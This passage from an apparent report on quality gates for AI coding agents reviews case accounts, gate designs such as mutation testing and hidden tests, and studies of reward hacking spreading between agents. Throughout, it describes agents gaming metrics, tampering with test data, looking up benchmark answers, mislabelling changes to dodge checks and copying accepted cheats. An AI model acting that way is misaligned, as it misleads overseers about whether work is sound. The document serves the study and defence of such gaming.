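The developer also let the agent suppress a linter warning if it gave a reason in the code. The agent could easily have used this to get around the gate, but the suppressions turned out to be a convenient place to start a review.

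### Fridays spent cleaning up

OpenAI's account gives the clearest example of neglect in a large codebase. A team there built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) says in *Harness engineering* that three engineers, later seven, directed Codex agents through roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review these but didn't have to, and other agents did nearly all the reviewing.

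The team's checks covered more of the code's structure than the example gate does. Custom linters limited file size, enforced naming rules and controlled which layers of the program could depend on which. Agents could also start the application, operate it through a browser and measure its response time. But few checks blocked a merge, because the team thought mistakes were easy to correct and waiting wasted too much time.

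Even so, the agents copied whatever patterns they found in the repository, including poor ones. The engineers were soon spending every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". None of the agents seems to have made the code worse to pass a check, so this looks like neglect rather than displacement.

The team responded by writing down more of its preferences as rules, such as using shared tools instead of writing new helper functions. Agents now regularly search the code for violations and propose repairs. Engineers can review most of these in under a minute, and the repairs then merge automatically.

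Lopopolo gives no figure for how much cleaning people still do and no measurements of the code before and after the change. He says the team doesn't know how well the structure of such a codebase will hold up over several years. The product was in use and the team was apparently happy with the result, but an outsider can't tell from the post whether the code is in good shape.

### A gate that counts structure

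*You can't review your way out of a god object*, a post on John Warren's blog, starts with another developer's project. Over about 30 weekends and 234 commits, an agent had built a 1,690-line file around one object that held almost everything. Each change had looked reasonable when the agent made it. Warren argues that a reviewer who sees one change at a time will approve all of them, and that a count of the whole program can reveal what the reviewer misses.

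His gate therefore has a ratchet, which compares each commit with the previous state of the code and rejects any that makes a count worse. If an object has six fields and the agent adds a seventh, the commit fails, even if the fixed limit is higher. A developer can allow an exception with a comment, which stays visible in the gate's output.

Warren tried the gate on five of his own repositories. Agents broke up all 35 files with more than 500 lines and all 68 functions with more than 80, and the roughly 2,300 tests still passed. He then made complexity the gate's main measure, because a function's length doesn't reliably show how complex it is. Warren doesn't report coupling or ask anyone else to judge the code, so we don't know how many of the splits made the code easier to work with. He had used the gate on these repositories for only about a week.

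Warren describes the gate as "completely blind to the behavioral half" of quality. His example is a numerical error that affected 60 of 66 groups of statistical results. The tests missed it because their sample data rested on the same wrong assumption as the code, and a separate reviewing model found it. The error shows a gap in what the gate checks, but nothing suggests that limits on size or complexity caused it. Warren's answer is to use the gate to check structure and a model to check behaviour.

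The gate's own faults appeared when he ran it on more repositories. In one, it reported 1,848 oversized files, nearly all from outside libraries. It also reported no long functions in Go and Python code, because it only counted them in JavaScript and TypeScript. The second fault is more dangerous, because an agent can work for months behind a check that always passes.

### A test that passed 85% of the time

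KubeStellar Console is a dashboard for managing groups of servers. Its only maintainer built it with two coding agents and wrote about it for CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project. After two good weeks, builds began to break and agents overwrote design decisions from the day before. The maintainer wrote instructions that covered about 90% of the usual reasons for rejecting a change, then added 32 nightly test suites that reached 91% coverage.

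In this case, the gate mostly worked. Over 82 days, about 81% of pull requests were good enough to accept, and bug reports led to merged fixes in roughly half an hour. The maintainer credits the checks and instructions rather than a better model. However, several things changed at once, and an accepted pull request doesn't necessarily contain well-written code.

One test nearly undermined the arrangement because it passed only about 85% of the time, whatever the change. It checked whether users could drag items across the screen. The gate therefore blocked good changes at random. With three independent tests like that, 39% of good changes would fail at least one. The maintainer says that weak changes also got through, but doesn't explain how. It took three days to find the cause, which was the timing of an animation.

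None of the four kinds of gaming fits this case, because the check itself was unreliable. Lopopolo's team often works around such failures by rerunning the test. A sound change would then fail this test twice only about 2% of the time, but a change with a real, intermittent fault would also get a second chance to pass.

The KubeStellar system also chooses its work based on how often the maintainer has accepted each type of change. In one category, the maintainer merged 11 pull requests and closed 129 without merging, so the system stopped working on that category. This saves effort on changes the maintainer usually rejects, but it could lead to neglect if the dashboard needs that kind of work and nobody else does it.

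### How the problems came to light

In most of these accounts, a person found the problem by using the program or reading the code. That may be partly because people can't write about faults that nobody has noticed. Displacement occurred in two of the eight accounts, both times on a small scale and with an experienced developer reading the code.

| Account | Checks and other review | Main problem | Kind | How it came to light | Response |
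|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wahl | browser tests; manual testing | agent changed the test data | tampering | manual testing | protected the data |
| Pinto and colleagues | line count; students read some code | unused code; false history | gaming within the metric; tampering | audit | proposed targets for features |
| Sumner | compiler and full test suite; AI reviewers, partial human reading | placeholders; regressions and unsafe code | gaming within the metric; gaps | monitoring; use after the merge; audit | stricter review, Miri, random-input tests |
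| Doernenburg | compiler; human reading | empty text for a missing token; repeated logic | displacement; neglect | human reading | corrected the agent |
| *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* | linters, tests, import rules; human and AI review | long chains of values; poor modularity | displacement; neglect | human and AI review | added import rules and AI design reviews |
| Lopopolo | linters, structural tests; mostly AI reviewers | agents copied poor patterns | neglect | engineers' weekly clean-up | written rules and clean-up agents |
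| Warren | size and complexity; tests and AI review | numerical error | gap | AI review | kept AI review for behaviour |
| CNCF | tests and coverage; maintainer's review | unreliable test | faulty check | good changes failed at random | repaired the test |

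## Evidence on designing gates that are harder to game

Most of the teams in those accounts changed their gate only after someone found what it missed. Researchers and developers have proposed changes that a team could make in advance. Few have tested them on an agent trying to pass the changed gate, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### Adding more metrics

One remedy for neglect or displacement is to measure the quality that suffered. This worked in the metrics-in-the-loop experiment, where the extra erosion disappeared once agents saw complexity as well as coverage. In theory, though, each new metric takes effort away from the qualities that are still unmeasured.

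A new metric can also have a loophole of its own. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a tool that scores agents on tasks from Jarmak's own repositories. For one day, it included a score based on recall, the share of the relevant material that the agent returned. An agent could get full marks by returning the whole repository. If 10 of 1,000 files are relevant, returning all 1,000 gives a recall of 10/10. Jarmak withdrew the score the next day and made F1 the default, which also takes account of precision, the share of the returned material that is relevant:

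F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Returning everything now gives a precision of 10/1,000 and an F1 of about 0.02. Jarmak warns that the new score can still reward other tricks, such as returning too little.

No choice of metric rules out gaming completely. Jarmak cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues for agents that can adopt any behaviour. If improving one reward function must never lower another, at least one of them has to be constant, which makes it useless as a target. Real agents have limited options, and the theorem doesn't establish how much an agent must optimise one measure before the other falls.

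Jarmak therefore advises assuming that a metric's validity depends on the agent, the actions available to it and the pressure on it. A coverage threshold that worked with one attempt per task needs rechecking when the team starts keeping the best of ten attempts or switches to a stronger model.

Averaging several metrics creates another single score that an agent can raise. Jarmak would let a rule block a change only if the organisation is unwilling to trade that rule away, and would use the other scores to explain results. The research Jarmak cites for combining different signals is about software testing and did not involve coding agents. Formica and colleagues searched for failures in simulation models using two guides, one derived from the specification and one written by an engineer. Using both together, they found failures that they did not find with either guide alone.

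### Hidden tests that change

Hidden tests make gaming within a metric and tampering harder, because an agent can't copy the answers to a test it has never seen or edit a test it can't reach. They help with neglect only if one of them tests the neglected quality.

SpecBench's hidden tests exposed a C compiler that was really a lookup table. But in *EvilGenie*, a model that read the code was better than hidden tests at recognising cheating.

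Keeping tests hidden can require restricting an agent's access to the internet and the repository's history, since both can contain the answers. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, found that one model's benchmark score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the company restricted access to both. Some of that drop may come from losing documentation that an honest agent would use.

The benchmark in Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which asks agents to write missing tests for real projects, had a similar problem. Newer models began looking up the projects' own fixes, and Scale Labs changed the data in July 2026 in response. A company's private code is less exposed to the public web, but an agent may still find answers in old branches or test logs.

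Hidden tests also become less effective with use, because an agent learns something each time one of them blocks its work. In the Microsoft experiment with the data table, agents saw only each test's name and result, yet many still wrote code to fit the tests. A team could run the hidden tests once, after the agent has finished, then move any that fail into the visible suite and write replacements. The agent that writes the code shouldn't write the hidden tests. How quickly a company would need to replace them is an open question.

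### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes copies of the program, plants one small fault in each and runs the test suite on every copy. The suite catches a fault if at least one test fails; otherwise the fault survives.

Suppose orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off:

```python
def discounted(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total

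def test_discounted():
    assert discounted(150) == 135
    assert discounted(50) == 50
```

The test executes every line, so coverage is 100%. The tool might plant these four faults:

| Planted fault | Result for 150 | Result for 50 | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0.9` becomes `0.8` | 120 | 50 | yes |
| the last line returns 0 | 135 | 0 | yes |
| `>=` becomes `<` | 150 | 45 | yes |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 135 | 50 | no |

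The last fault removes the discount from an order of exactly 100 euros, and no test covers that amount. Adding `assert discounted(100) == 90` would catch it.

The original test catches three of the four faults, or 75%. *Compound Maintainer Gates for AI Coding Agents* (Daily AI in Testing Briefing, 2026) recommends 75% as the pass mark, so a gate with that threshold would accept the test even though it lacks the missing case. A team could start with that threshold, but the recommendation isn't evidence that 75% is the right number.

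Mutation testing addresses gaming of the coverage metric. It plants faults in the code and checks whether the tests catch them, and a test that calls a function but checks nothing will miss nearly all of them. In the analytics dashboard, it exposed weak tests that could not be seen from the coverage figure. This doesn't show that an agent given a target mutation score will write good tests.

The agent could write a test that asserts whatever the code returns now. Like the earlier test that expected 40 euros, such a test can catch many planted faults, yet it would fail if someone fixed the real one. Mutation testing can't detect this because it uses the current code as the standard for correct behavior.

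The main drawback is computing time. With 300 planted faults and a test suite that takes 20 seconds, running the whole suite once for each fault takes 100 minutes. A team can reduce this time by planting faults only in the lines that changed. Some planted faults don't alter the program's behaviour, so no test can catch them, and a pass mark of 100% would often be impossible to reach.

### Running new tests on the old code

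A test for a bug fix should fail before the fix and pass after it. A gate can check this by adding only the new tests to the old version of the program and running them. A test without assertions will usually pass on the old code, and the gate then rejects it. This check also addresses gaming within a metric, and it requires little more than one extra run of the new tests.

Daily AI in Testing Briefing recommends this check as a defence against tests that enforce a fault, but it stops only some of them. If the discount fault is already in the old code, the test that expects 40 euros passes there, so the gate rejects the test. But if the agent introduces the same fault in a new function, the test fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, then passes on the new code, so the gate accepts it. An empty test that imports the new function would be accepted for the same reason.

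The check also doesn't suit every change. After a refactoring, the tests should pass on both the old and new code, and so should a new test for something that already worked. Whether the gate applies the check therefore has to depend on the kind of change. If the agent labels the change, it can avoid the check by calling a bug fix a refactoring. Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often generated tests enforce a fault, but didn't test this remedy.

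### Limits on the size and place of a change

A gate can also limit which files an agent changes and how much it changes. Limiting which files it can change mainly addresses tampering. In Jarmak's own review pipeline, the gate takes its rules from the main version of the code, so a proposed change can't weaken the rules that apply to it. If the rules are missing, the check fails, whereas an empty set of rules would let everything through. The protected files have to include everything that determines what the tests check, as Wahl's altered sample data showed.

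Limits on the size of changes are meant to stop agents from improving a score by deleting or rewriting large parts of a program. *Goodharting Prevention in Agent Systems* (Phoenix, 2026) suggests a penalty proportional to the number of lines added and deleted, divided by the size of the codebase. It would apply the penalty only while existing code is being polished, since new features need large changes, but it reports no results.

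A size limit could easily cause displacement. In the shipping example, a penalty on edits would encourage agents to import the function from billing rather than move it to a shared module. It would also encourage them to split their work into small pull requests, which may be too short for SonarQube to check for coverage and duplication.

The drawbacks of limiting where an agent can edit can also outweigh the benefits. In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a gate that required a permit file with every pull request to his application, Zabriskie. The permit listed the paths the change could touch, the change's risk level and the test commands offered as evidence. Riskier changes also needed a proof file, generated by running those commands on the current code. Meiklejohn had built the gate because agents kept acknowledging his written rules and then breaking them.

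He found that the gate had failed four times in the last hundred automated check runs, about a week of work. Each time, one of the listed test commands had failed, and the ordinary test jobs had caught the same failure on the same pull request. No change had gone outside its permitted paths.

Every merge from the main branch invalidated the proof file, so agents had to rerun the builds and tests to replace it. In a busy week, this could happen five or six times on one branch. The number of reruns therefore rose with the pace of work, but the gate caught no additional problems, and Meiklejohn removed it.

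A week without violations is a small sample, and the gate may have deterred some violations. Counting out-of-scope changes after its removal would help show whether it did. But the permit came with the pull request, so an agent could satisfy the gate by listing enough paths. Meiklejohn still wants agents to declare what they intend to change, but he objects to a check that repeats the other tests at the most expensive moment.

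### Reading a random sample

All the changes so far depend on someone knowing what to check. A person who reads the code can notice neglect or displacement that nobody anticipated, but reading everything is slow. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, in which the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.0 to 10.5 days after AI use began. Reading a random sample of the code after it is merged avoids that delay.

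Suppose 5% of the changes that pass the gate hide a serious defect, and a reviewer always spots it. A reviewer who checks 20 randomly chosen changes has about a 64% chance of finding at least one defect (1 − 0.95²⁰). Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 reviews. If the reviewer spots only half the defects, the chance of finding at least one in 20 reviews falls to about 40%.

A clean sample therefore provides little reassurance. Even if the reviewer misses nothing, finding no defects in 20 changes is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true defect rate of up to about 14%. Sampling also leaves most defects in place. A team that merges 400 changes a month with a 5% defect rate has 20 defective changes, and reviewing 20 changes finds one of them on average. The purpose of sampling is to learn what the gate misses, so the team can look for similar cases and decide whether to add a check.

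The sample has to include changes that nothing flagged. Jarmak points out that reviewing only disputed cases misses the ones where two automatic checks make the same mistake. Phoenix recommends auditing three randomly chosen closed issues in each cycle, but his example script takes the first three on the list. The script also repeats the verification each issue had already passed, which can catch a regression but not a problem the verification never covered. If 5% of closed issues had defects, perfect reviews of three random ones would find a defect only 14% of the time.

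Random review is also poor at finding slow decline, as in Warren's 1,690-line file, so the reviewer should probably spend some time on whole files or modules.

### Checking the gate against expert judgement

A gate can become less informative while its scores improve. Jarmak cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a system optimised a learned score while a separate model measured quality. Quality rose at first, then fell as the learned score continued to rise. Both measures came from models, so a software team can't use the turning point to predict when its own gate will fail.

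Jarmak recommends having agents complete a fixed set of tasks, comparing the gate's verdicts with those of experts, and repeating this with later agents on the same tasks. In one of Jarmak's examples, experts find defects in 40 pieces of work and none in another 80. A checker that flags 32 of the 40 and 12 of the 80 detects 80% of the defective work and wrongly flags 15% of the sound work. These two figures are more useful than overall agreement, which can be high when defects are rare even if the checker finds none of them.

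The comparison can reveal any of the four kinds of gaming if the experts see the tests and settings as well as the code. It is expensive because ordinary samples contain few defects. At a 2% defect rate, a sample of 100 changes would contain about two, so missing one would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak therefore suggests including extra defective cases and weighting the results afterwards. Even with 40 defects in each sample, a fall in detection from 80% to 60% is only about two standard errors, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

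Experts are noisy too. METR found that maintainers rejected patches their own projects had merged. Still, the gap between test results and expert judgments can be large. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports METR's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but on tasks of about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval.

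If the relationship weakens, Jarmak advises finding out why before changing the threshold, since raising it puts more pressure on a metric that may already be failing. The cause could also be a change in the experts' standards or in the work itself. Jarmak's framework is designed to stop publishing results when its scores no longer match how often merged changes survive for 30 days, but it has never run on live data.

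### What an accepted shortcut does to later agents

A shortcut that passes the gate becomes part of what later agents read. In a Harvard Business School preprint, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents copy such shortcuts. Each agent received a programming problem whose visible tests contained one wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, labelled accepted or rejected.

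In teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that produced their own records, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Because the teams produced their own records, the agents that saw a cheat may have had problems on which cheating was easier. When Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record, the cheating rate rose from 44% with none to 96% with one for Luna, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

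Correcting the record to show that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, got a very different result. He planted an approved test shortcut in a repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No agent copied or removed the shortcut. If the runs were independent, the true rate of copying in that set-up is probably below 1.5%.

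The two results conflict less than they appear to. Mawer used Claude Code, and the one Claude model in Vaid's experiments never copied either. Vaid's tasks also had no honest way to pass, whereas an agent in an ordinary repository usually has one and so has less need for a shortcut. Mawer blames the acceptance rules, not the codebase. Vaid's results give this some support, because 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after being told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Neither study shows how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the task.

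Claude models can copy shortcuts from code they are shown. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave agents code from a model that had learned to manipulate test results during training. With code from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 used a shortcut in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in under 1%.

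When agents passed code along a chain, honest solutions generally reduced the share of shortcuts across the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, shortcuts persisted in several chains. This fits the idea that agents copy more when they have no easy honest way to pass. Review by the coding agent or a separate model reduced shortcuts in the delivered code, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

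Mawer also found that agents left the approved shortcut in place in all 200 runs. Even if its agents never copy anything, a team that finds a shortcut in a sampled review shouldn't expect later agents to clean it up unless someone makes that their task.
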